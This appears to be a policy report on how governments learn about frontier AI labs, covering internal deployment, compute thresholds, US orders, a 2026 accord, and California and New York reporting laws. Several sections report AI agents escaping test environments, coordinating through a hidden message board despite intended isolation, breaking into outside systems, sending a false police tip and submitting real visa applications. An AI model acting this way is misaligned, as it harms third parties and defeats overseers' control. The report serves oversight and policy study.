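# What governments know about activity inside frontier AI labs

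## What a government would need to know about an AI lab

A frontier AI lab, or frontier developer, is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. These models can write, reason, program and carry out long tasks on a computer. Only a few companies train them, most of them in the United States and China. A government needs information from inside these companies if it wants to regulate them, buy from them, protect them from spies or prepare for what they will release next. Some of that information reaches officials through legal filings, tests, contracts, satellite pictures or employees who talk, and some never reaches them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, says that the public and policymakers have limited knowledge of how advanced models are made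 and tested, particularly those that companies use only in-house.

What a government would want to know changes as a model moves from plan to product.

### The life of a model

Before training a model, a company reserves or buys a very large number of specialized chips, finds data centers to house them and decides roughly how much computation to use. Training takes "considerable planning which includes the upfront allocation of compute resources", according to a recital to the EU AI Act reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, so a company knows early that a run will be large. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, discuss a proposal to make developers notify regulators when they commit these resources. An official would want to know that a run is coming, how big it will be, where it will happen and what the company hopes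 to get out of it. The company may still change any of these plans.

The main training run, called pre-training, comes next. The developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until it has learned the patterns in those examples. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, so a government would now need to know where the copies are and who could take one, as well as whether a run exists and how large it is. The European Commission counts a model's lifecycle from the start of this run and includes the company's later work on the model, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines*.

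Post-training then turns the raw model into something useful. Developers show it chosen examples, reward good outputs and penalize bad ones, and alternate training with testing until they are satisfied with the results. The model learns to refuse dangerous requests at this stage, but the company may also keep versions that never refuse. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) reports that labs often use such "helpful-only" models in their own research. Because one pre-training run can lead to several models, an official would want to know which versions exist, what the company rewarded in each and who has authority to change them.

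Throughout this process, the company tests whether the model's safeguards hold and what the model can do, including whether it could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network. The stages overlap, and employees may be using a model heavily while its development continues.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making a system available exclusively to the organization that developed it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) considers this too narrow because it excludes a model that the company both sells to the public and uses to work on its own training code. The wider definition is more useful to officials, since the copy used inside the lab may differ considerably from the one on sale. According to Kwon and Casper, an internal model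 may run with fewer safeguards, read the company's private code and launch training runs, and staff with the right permissions can rewrite its standing instructions. The internal version also keeps changing. Outside customers want stable versions, but the company can adjust its own copy continuously, so there is no natural time to inspect it.

Charnock and colleagues drew up a list of questions that an official could use almost unchanged. It covers how a company's internal models relate to its public ones, which tasks the internal models do, and whether they work without human direction for seconds, hours or days. It also covers what proportion of changes to the training code a human expert reviews, which uses the company forbids, and about how many employees have access. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the testing group Apollo Research,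 suggests also asking which decisions, such as starting a large training run, the company reserves for people.

A government would also need to know whether anything went wrong. In one incident that Pistillo and colleagues recount, OpenAI's monitoring system flagged an AI agent's behavior within 15 minutes, a person began a review three minutes later, and the company stopped the run 2.5 hours after that. Outsiders know these times because OpenAI chose to publish them. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers report near misses as well as actual harm.

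In June 2026 Anthropic released one new model in two forms. Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, went to a small number of trusted partners, while Fable 5, with extra safeguards in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, was for general use. With a limited release, a government would want to know who the partners are and which safeguards have been lifted for them. After a public release, users complain about the model, researchers test it, journalists write about it and competitors compare it with their own. Kwon and Casper point out that internal deployment produces no signals of this kind, so outside scrutiny begins after the company has made most of the choices that a government might have wanted to influence. They contrast this with nuclear power, where US inspectors work on site with live monitoring data, and with medicines, where companies must submit trial protocols before testing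 begins.

### Training compute and thresholds

Lawmakers have relied heavily on one of these facts, the size of the training run. They measure it by training compute, the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) in the run. Each operation is a single step of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication. Training compute is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, which measures a chip's speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at 312 trillion FLOP per second. By the same arithmetic, 10,000 such chips would pass 10^25 FLOP in a little over five weeks and 10^26 in about a year if they ran at full speed throughout, which real chips do not. Several laws set a compute threshold at one of those two figures, and a developer whose run crosses it has obligations to the government,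 such as submitting a notification.

The case for using compute rests on scaling laws, the observed pattern that models trained with more computation make smaller prediction errors. Smaller errors tend to go with greater abilities. Heim and Koessler add that a company can calculate the figure cheaply and estimate it before training starts, and that a cloud provider can check it without seeing trade secrets. Because computation costs money, a threshold also spares small firms. Direct measures of capability would track risk better, but nobody can take them before the model exists.

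AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111*, part of the EU AI Act, calls training compute only "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities". It counts the compute used for fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data toward the total. Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run, partly because fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to its compute when they wrote. That argument is weaker now. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that improvements increasingly come from post-training and from giving models more computing time when they are used.

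Computation at the time of use, which engineers call inference, is the harder problem. In an example from *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), a model trained with 10^24 FLOP and given 10,000 times as much computation when it runs might perform like one trained with 10^27. Its training computation would still be well below a threshold of 10^25 or 10^26. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares the existing threshold regimes and finds none that attaches a duty to inference. Running a model this way is expensive, so it is hard to offer to millions of customers, but a lab with its own chips could do it much more easily for a few internal users.

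A fixed compute threshold also covers more companies every year as chips improve and budgets grow. The median projection in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) is that 165 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 will exceed 10^26. That may be more than officials could follow closely. Heim and Koessler want thresholds used only as an initial filter, which seems right. A government can use training compute to decide which companies to question, but can infer little from it about what they will answer.

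### Four ways of knowing

Officials can learn a fact about a lab from the company's reports, their own tests, outsiders' inferences, or an insider. Recording the source is useful because each kind can be wrong for different reasons.

**Reported by the company.** A company's own reports can cover the most, because nobody else sees as much. Their main weakness is what they leave out. Pistillo and colleagues find that companies disclose internal use voluntarily, sporadically and each by its own metrics, and that the reports published with new models describe the model but not how the company runs its research. A report can also give a conclusion without the evidence for it. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it raised its assessment of catastrophic risk from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent incident disclosures. An official can learn from this that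 the company has become less sure, but would need the test results and incident records to judge whether "low" is right.

Officials who test a model can measure its abilities instead of relying on the company's claims, but they can test only the version the company gives them. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists ways a developer could make a model look less dangerous than it is: supply a weaker version, put little effort into drawing out its abilities, skip a relevant test, or leave out a key result.

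A test can mislead officials even when nobody intends to deceive them. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explains that Fable 5 passes certain questions about hacking, biology and chemistry to Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model. An official who put those questions to the public product would be measuring Opus 4.8. To avoid this kind of error, *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends that government agencies also get access to models without the safeguards. Models have also become better at telling a test from real use, and may behave differently in each. No test of a model can show what the company is using it for.

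A government can learn about a lab's hardware without the lab's cooperation, from satellite images, power use, building permits and sales records. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes what the research group Epoch AI found using mostly public sources. Epoch traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but it located the buildings for only 15% of the 20.2 million. Epoch looked only for large sites, so a government with its own intelligence services could presumably find more. According to the paper, satellites reliably detect data centers above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. Even a complete map would show only computing capacity, because the same building can be used to train a new model one month and answer customers' questions the next, or to run internal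 research the whole time.

An employee who becomes a whistleblower can tell a government what the other routes miss, such as an intention, a buried result or an unannounced model. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) treats whistleblower protection as a separate remedy, alongside disclosure and outside evaluation. But officials cannot count on a whistleblower coming forward. An employee has to notice the problem, understand it, know whom to tell and accept the risk to their career, and they may have seen only part of the company and misread it. There may also be no witness, since Pistillo and colleagues calculate from companies' own figures that staff review less than 0.01% of what AI agents do inside the labs.

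### Who in the government knows

When a government knows something about a lab, often only a few people in one office know it. Restricting access is reasonable because a lab's reports may contain trade secrets, or details that would help a thief or a hacker. Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies publish summaries and give the sensitive parts to regulators in confidence. Kolt and colleagues want the recipients to have strong information security, technical skill, legal authority and independence. Few offices are likely to have all of these. Kolt and colleagues expect that different agencies might receive different material, with cybersecurity findings going to cybersecurity specialists and biological findings to biology specialists.

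Different parts of a government may know different things about an AI lab. An office that tests models may have no power to order a lab to do anything. A regulator with that power may never see the results, and a legislator may not know that there was a test. Secrecy rules can stop them from comparing what they know. So for any given fact, it matters which office has it and whom that office is allowed to tell.

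### Hidden models and the concentration of power

The serious worry about what labs keep to themselves, most of which is ordinary business, is that a small group could control a very strong model that nobody else has. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* argues that AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking could let a few people seize power even in an established democracy. A conventional coup needs soldiers and officials, who can refuse, but leaders with an AI workforce loyal only to them would need far fewer of these people. Forethought also names two other risk factors, secret loyalties that are hard to detect in a model and exclusive access to the most dangerous capabilities. Stix and colleagues raise a similar concern on economic grounds, that a lab using AI to speed up its own research could pull far ahead of everyone else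 undetected.

The nearest real case is an earlier Mythos model, which could find and exploit software flaws at scale. Anthropic limited access to its staff and a small set of outsiders because of what the model could do in the wrong hands. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos* argues that the model made one path to a coup feel like a near-term threat. That may be right, but the case is also partly reassuring. As Charnock and colleagues note, Anthropic published the benchmark results and the jump in hacking ability before any general release, so people without access could still ask about the model.

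A model that is both exclusive and unknown would be much harder to deal with. A court, a legislature, a police force or a rival company might be able to stop its owners, but only after learning that the model exists. Kwon and Casper call the problem circular: "oversight requires information that only oversight could compel." It also may not be enough for one office to know. Forethought's list of likely coup leaders includes heads of state and military officials as well as the heads of AI projects. If the only officials who know about a model answer to someone involved in the coup, and secrecy rules forbid them to tell a court or a legislature, they may be unable to stop it.

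## What US federal orders make labs report

The United States has tried only once to make frontier labs report routinely to the federal government, through an order that President Biden issued in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. No federal order since then has required a lab to describe a training run before it starts. Officials now rely on a voluntary pledge, a task force that demands accident reports, and the disclosure rules for any company that sells shares to the public.

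### Executive Order 14110

Section 4.2 of Biden's Executive Order 14110 told the Commerce Department to collect information from any company developing, or intending to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The term meant a broadly capable model that could seriously threaten national security, the economy or public health. The order relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which gives the president powers over industry for national defense. Section 705 lets the president demand reports, inspect records and take testimony, including for studies of the country's industrial base. Willful refusal is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The risk of prison would probably deter a frontier lab's executives, even though the fine is too small to matter to the lab.

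The order required a company to report its current and planned training activities and how it protected them from sophisticated attackers. The company also had to report who owned and held the model weights and what security measures protected them. It had to share the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something harmful, and describe what the company had done in response. Anyone who acquired or held a very large computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power.

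The order set provisional thresholds for these duties:

| What the company had | Threshold |
|---|---|
| A general model | More than 10^26 operations in training |
| A model trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA | More than 10^23 operations in training |
| A computing cluster | A theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, in one data center, with links faster than 100 gigabits per second |

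The biological threshold was a thousand times lower, presumably because a specialized model can be dangerous at a much smaller size. The cluster threshold corresponds to roughly 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, at about 10^15 operations per second each. At full theoretical speed, such a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in under twelve days. Outside estimates put the training compute of GPT-4, the best-known model of the time, at about 2 × 10^25 operations, so the order targeted the next generation of models.

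In September 2024 Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule to make this reporting quarterly. A company would notify the bureau in any quarter in which it carried out a training run above 10^26 operations or acquired a large cluster, or planned to do either within the next six months. The bureau would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them and seven days to answer any follow-up. The bureau expected the rule to cover no more than 15 companies.

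The six-month horizon was the most useful part of the proposal. Officials would still have depended on the company's own answers, but they would have learned about a large training run while the company was still planning it. No federal arrangement gives them that notice today.

It is hard to tell how much information the government collected. The White House announced in January 2024 that Commerce had begun using the Act to compel reports from developers, especially safety test results, and the bureau ran a pilot survey later that year. The government did not publish the answers. The Act treats such information as confidential unless the president decides that withholding it would harm the national defense, so even a full set of reports might have stayed within a few offices. Commerce had not finalized the rule when Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025.

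The revocation canceled the instruction to Commerce but did not change the Defense Production Act. A president could therefore issue a similar order without new legislation, provided that section 705 is in force. The section expires unless Congress extends it, and the extension that applied when Biden signed the order ran only to September 30, 2025. An official who wants to revive the duty would first need to confirm that a later extension is in effect. Critics argued that a power to survey defense industries does not cover ongoing supervision of commercial AI, and no court settled the question while the order was in force.

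Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 concerns government access to AI models before release. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the framework for this access as voluntary.

### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a pledge on AI safety. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, drafted the text, and that Amazon and Microsoft, which develops its own models, attended the meeting but did not sign. According to *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (AFP, 2026), the pledge is under 400 words long and has four substantive points.

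The companies promise "robust internal controls" in areas including cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and each company has to judge for itself what counts as robust. They also promise to keep their AI from hacking other systems "in unintended ways", a phrase that reflects the summer's accidents.

Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that each company also commits to work with an "independent external auditor" who assesses whether the controls work. A committee of the company's board then evaluates what the internal and external auditors have found. Neither news agency mentions a clause for passing those findings on to the government.

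The companies also agreed to hold regular meetings, and any officials who attend might learn something. The last paragraph says it may "make sense to codify these steps" in law over time.

The Accord has no penalty for companies that break it and no mechanism for holding them liable. Trump called it "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee it. Eric Barbry, a French lawyer interviewed by AFP, asked who would punish a company that failed to comply, but added that such codes "cannot simply be brushed aside" while calls for regulation grow. Elon Musk, who signed for xAI, said the companies were "grading each other's homework".

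Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already doing some of this or had promised to. The Accord could still help a government indirectly. If the companies keep their word, they will produce audit reports and board papers about their controls, which a government could later obtain through a subpoena or a new statute.

### The Super Intelligence Force

A few days after the signing, Trump named four officials to lead a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Emil Michael, the Pentagon's undersecretary for research and engineering; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. The task force's name follows a September 29 executive order directing agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence",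 which is why recent federal documents refer to "SI".

The task force answers to Trump and the White House chief of staff. It has no statutory authority or budget (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*), and it cannot order a lab to produce a document. But its leaders' own agencies have legal powers. The FTC can issue compulsory demands for information, and the Pentagon can pressure a lab through its contracts.

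The task force made its first demand within a week, on October 9. It announced that AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm, and warned them against "delayed notification". The leaders called this "not optional". Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, print the whole statement and observe that it leaves enforcement and penalties unclear. It also omits most of what a company would need to comply: it does not define an incident, set a deadline in hours or days, or specify whether "immediately" runs from the event or from when the company finds out.

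The task force may fill some of these gaps. On October 15 it adopted a charter, which started a 120-day period for settling how the government should handle the technology. By that count the period ends on February 12, 2027. Michael is to build a system for labs to give early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards). Clayton and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, will run a working group on the Accord. The President's science advisers will write a report on AI risk, with a part on "model control and accountability". The meeting did not cover any new laws or rules, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

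The next day, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the National Security Agency (NSA) published a more precise document, which gives guidance on incidents during the training and evaluation of AI agents. It sets out ten voluntary practices (gHale, 2026, *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents*). They apply especially to unreleased models and models with reduced safeguards.

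The guidance defines a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent compromises its operator's limits by taking significant actions that nobody instructed. An event counts even if it affects nobody outside the company, but not if an attacker's hidden instructions were the main cause. A near miss is an event that fell short of an incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. The guidance sets up channels through which companies can share both kinds of event with the three agencies. It also calls on companies to preserve evidence, keep tamper-evident logs, and find the root cause before restarting a system. In *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, Hoefer (2026) thinks near misses may be especially valuable, because a series of them can reveal which controls repeatedly come close to failing.

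Hoefer also recognizes that a company might hold back because a candid report sets out what failed, who knew and when, which a plaintiff or prosecutor would also want to know. The task force makes this problem worse because Ferguson's FTC is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and the research nonprofit METR over AI agents that escaped their test environments. A lab that reports to the task force is therefore reporting partly to its investigator. A promise to keep incident reports out of enforcement cases would encourage candor, but the government would give up some of its ability to punish negligence.

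Channels for sharing incident information are also at an early stage. NIST's bulletin *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (November 2, 2026) still lists such sharing as an area for future work.

### How late the news arrived in 2026

The incidents that led to these measures show roughly how quickly the government learns of an accident inside a lab. In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack when several of them escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then searched its own records and found that its models had broken into the systems of three organizations. In October it disclosed that a test model had sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police, and that another incident had involved the State Department. In that incident, a model was supposed to practice on a copy of a government form. When it could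 not load the copy, it found the real form online and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications. The department processed none of them.

| Incident | When it happened | When the lab found it | When officials heard | When the public heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | July 8–13 | July 20 | No date published | July 21 |
| Anthropic models break into three organizations | From April | July 23–24 | No date published | July 30 |
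| False tip to Philadelphia police | July | Late September | Early October | October 9 |
| Visa applications | One in May, 19 in August | Late September | October 8 | October 9 |

The dates for Hugging Face come from Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026), and the dates for the three organizations come from Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The last two rows draw on Hoefer and on Curi and colleagues.

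Most of the delay came before the company knew what had happened. The May visa application went unnoticed for about four months, and Anthropic then took a week or two to tell the State Department. Philadelphia's police complained that the false tip took roughly two months to detect and report, and nearly all of that time was detection. A rule requiring notice within a set number of hours of discovery would have shortened only the shorter wait between discovery and notice. An official who wants faster news should also ask labs how much of their agents' activity they monitor and how soon a person looks at an alert.

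The Hugging Face case is stranger because Hugging Face announced the breach on July 16, before OpenAI knew its own agents were responsible. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer worried about its data. According to Forlini, it traced the attack to its agents on July 20. Calcalistech, drawing on reporting by Reuters, says the two companies first discussed the breach around that date. For several days, then, neither the government nor OpenAI could have learned the cause from an incident report, because nobody knew enough to write one.

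On June 27, 11 days before the main attack began, a security tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity, which staff traced to agents using an improvised message board to move through the company's network. The staff on call decided that the test could continue. An internal team had seen an agent using the board about a month earlier, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Under the October guidance, the June episode would probably qualify as a control incident, or at least as a near miss, and a same-day report would have reached officials before the main attack. But the guidance did not yet exist, and staff who saw no need to stop the test might not have reported the episode anyway.

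One disclosure can lead to another. Anthropic began its search two days after OpenAI's announcement and reviewed 141,006 test runs. The two victims it could reach had not noticed the intrusions. Without OpenAI's disclosure, these incidents might have stayed unknown for much longer. But the search covered only cybersecurity tests. One of the visa applications already existed by then, and the company did not find it until late September.

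In its account of the July findings, Anthropic says it notified its testing partner and the affected organizations but does not mention notifying the government. By October the company was briefing the White House and each agency involved. Its public report described incidents on federal, state and local government websites but did not name the government bodies involved because some of them asked it not to, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). A member of Congress who read only the public report would not have known which agencies were involved.

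Officials used compulsory powers only after the disclosures. In late August, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI, and other states asked it to preserve documents. In September, senators from both parties sent OpenAI questions (ABC News, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup Hugging*, 2026). A subpoena can produce far more than a voluntary report, including internal messages about who ignored which alert, but investigators must first know that something happened.

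### Securities filings

Federal securities law requires some labs to disclose information, though Congress wrote it to protect investors. A company that wants to sell shares to the public must file a registration statement, usually on Form S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). It must include audited accounts, a description of the business, the main shareholders, significant lawsuits and the risks that could hurt the company. False or misleading statements can lead to lawsuits and government penalties, so the filing deserves more trust than a blog post.

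Anthropic submitted a confidential draft of its prospectus to the SEC on June 1, 2026, and the public version followed on October 26. The SEC therefore had a detailed description of the company for nearly five months before the public did. Its reviewers check how well these drafts inform investors, and they have no particular reason to look for dangerous capabilities. At least 20 business days after the review ends, the SEC publishes its staff's questions and the company's replies, which may contain information missing from the prospectus.

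Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its public positions on AI could expose it to investigations, licensing restrictions and "targeted immigration or visa actions affecting our personnel" (quoted in Rahman, 2026, *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump*). This shows what the company fears, or at least what its lawyers thought prudent to mention. Lawyers draft such warnings to protect the company from later claims that it hid a danger, so the warnings list what could happen and can be a poor guide to how likely those events are or whether they have already happened.

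Form S-1 has no item for the size of the next training run, the results of a red-team test, the security of model weights or the uses of an unreleased model. A company has to include such facts only if they are material, meaning a reasonable investor would consider them important. A theft of weights might well be material, but a model helping a tester with a dangerous biology question might not be if the company fixed the problem before release. At a company as large as Google's parent, even a very expensive training run could be too small a part of the business to require separate mention.

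A listed company must also report a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors. Private companies do not have this duty. The rule covers incidents that endanger the company's own systems or the information on them. If a listed lab had been in OpenAI's position in July, the rule might not have covered its agents' attack on another company. It could have covered an intrusion into the lab's own network, and OpenAI's agents did read 956 stored secrets on OpenAI's systems, according to Axios.

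### Bills in Congress

Congress could replace these partial duties with one written for AI. In July 2026 Representative Obernolte introduced the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026), a bill for federal oversight of how companies develop and deploy frontier AI. On September 29, the day of the Accord, opponents in the Senate blocked a bill that would have made review of advanced models mandatory.

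The federal steps that followed came from the executive branch. Hoefer, writing on November 3, describes the task force's demand and the agencies' voluntary guidance, but no new statute. For now, the US legal deadlines for reporting an AI incident to a government, as opposed to a conventional data breach or a loss to investors, come from the states.

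## What California, New York and Illinois receive from labs

Three states have laws requiring frontier developers to report to them. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) take effect on January 1, 2027. Both draw heavily on SB 53, so most of its definitions also apply in those states.

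These laws cover more of the activity inside a lab than any federal rule does. The law firm Mintz (2026) points out that the California and New York acts apply even to models that a company uses only internally. All three states also require regular summaries of the risks from internal use.

### Which companies have to file

The enacted text of SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes, so post-training can push a model over the threshold. A company that intends to pass 10^26 becomes a frontier developer when the run starts, but it does not have to tell the state.

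A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Every frontier developer must report serious incidents and publish basic facts about each model it releases. Only large developers must publish a safety framework and submit summaries about internal use, and only they face fines.

The revenue test leaves a gap. A new lab with billions of dollars from investors and no product could train a model using well over 10^26 operations and still have almost no revenue. It would not have to produce a framework or an internal-use summary for California, and it would not have to publish anything about the model until it gave outsiders access. It would have to report a serious incident, but the state could not fine it under SB 53 for failing to do so.

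California keeps no register of the companies that SB 53 covers, so the first sign that a company considers itself covered may be a framework on its website. By January 1, 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions. It must consider, among other things, whether anyone other than the developer can verify that a company meets them.

### The framework and the release report

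A large developer must describe in its safety framework how it decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does about such a risk, and how it uses outside assessors. The framework must also cover the security of unreleased model weights and the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the developer's oversight. The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

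"Catastrophic risk" here means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

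SB 53 does not set a standard that a framework has to meet. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, developers only have to say whether and how they assess, mitigate and manage risks. Two companies can therefore use different thresholds and tests, and officials may be unable to compare their frameworks. But a large developer must follow its own framework, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The framework is probably most useful as a list of promises that officials can check against later documents.

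Every frontier developer must publish its transparency report by the time it releases a model. The report must include the release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on using it. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and say how far outside evaluators were involved. It can put all this in the system card, the long document that labs usually publish alongside a new model.

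Deploying a model triggers this report. SB 53 defines deployment as letting a third party use, modify or copy a model, or combine it with other software, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A lab can therefore use a model in-house for months, and let outside testers try it, without publishing anything about it. A limited release like that of Anthropic's Mythos 5 would presumably count as deployment if the trusted partners used the model in their own work, but not if they mainly tested it.

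A company may redact parts of the documents it publishes under SB 53 to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing what it is protecting, and keep the full version for five years. SB 53 doesn't expressly give the state a right to see that version, so an official would need the company's cooperation or a legal demand such as a subpoena.

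### Summaries of risk from internal use

The most unusual item is a confidential summary that a large developer must send to California's Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's response to disasters. It covers "any assessment" the developer has made of the catastrophic risk from using its frontier models internally. The summary is due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and gives to the Office in writing.

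A summary mainly gives the company's own view. It can show that the company looked for catastrophic risk during the quarter and what it concluded. If the company names the models it assessed, the Office may learn of an unreleased model long before the public does. Comparing successive summaries may be more informative than reading one alone. If a new risk appears, or a conclusion moves from "very low" to "low" as Anthropic's public one did, something has changed inside the lab or in the company's understanding of it, and the official can ask the company about the change.

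SB 53 does not specify what a summary must contain. It need not list the company's internal models or give their training compute, the tasks they perform, the number of employees with access, or the share of the models' work that people review. On a literal reading, a company could comply with a few paragraphs that state a conclusion and omit the tests behind it. Because the law requires a summary of "any" assessment, a company that made none has nothing to summarize. The company's framework partly closes this gap, because it must describe how the company assesses risk from internal use, and the company must do what it describes. An official should therefore compare each summary with the framework to find assessments that the company promised but did not mention.

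The definition of catastrophic risk leaves out much of what a government might worry about. If a model doubled the speed of a lab's research and so gave it a large lead, a summary could omit this unless the company thought it raised the risk of mass casualties or enormous damage. If a model faithfully helped a few executives seize power, under their close supervision and without helping with weapons of mass destruction, its actions would not fit any of the specified kinds of conduct. The definition also excludes risks from lawful activity of the federal government. A reassuring summary is therefore not evidence about whether power is becoming dangerously concentrated.

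A lab could also start using a new model the day after it files and not report it for three months, by which time the model may have changed considerably. The Office can ask follow-up questions, but SB 53 gives it no express power to demand the underlying assessment, inspect the lab or interview staff.

The Office must restrict internal-use summaries to staff with "a specific need to know the information", and the summaries are exempt from the California Public Records Act. SB 53 expressly allows the Office and the attorney general to pass incident reports to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but that provision does not mention the summaries. The Office may therefore believe it cannot share one with a legislator or federal official who asks for it.

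### Incident reports

A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the Office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the company must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. That authority need not be the Office, so the Office may learn of the incident later. The report must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use. Members of the public can also file reports.

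California defines an incident so narrowly that most accidents fall outside the definition. Loss of control over a model and unauthorized access to model weights count only if they cause death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of a lab's best model, the lab would not have to file an incident report with California unless someone got hurt. Harm from a catastrophic risk that materializes also counts. The only incident that requires no injury or damage is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring. This counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

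Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that SB 53 did not cover the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026, and that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, considers the omission a mistake. Governor Newsom had vetoed Wiener's earlier and broader bill, SB 1047.

The provision on deception comes closest to fitting that case. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) reports that most of the agents were copies of an unreleased research model. OpenAI meant to keep them isolated from one another, but they found a way to communicate. To treat this as reportable, OpenAI would have had to conclude that the agents were deceiving it and that the episode revealed a materially greater catastrophic risk. A cautious lawyer could easily conclude otherwise.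 Anthropic's false homicide tip and its 20 visa applications are even further from the definition.

OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August 2026 it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*; Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

### New York's register and shorter deadline

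Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and its final version on March 27, 2026. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes the final version as closer to California's law, with some marked differences. Both laws use thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million, and both define an incident the same way. The framework and release report cover the same topics in both states, although New York requires the framework to cover them "in detail".

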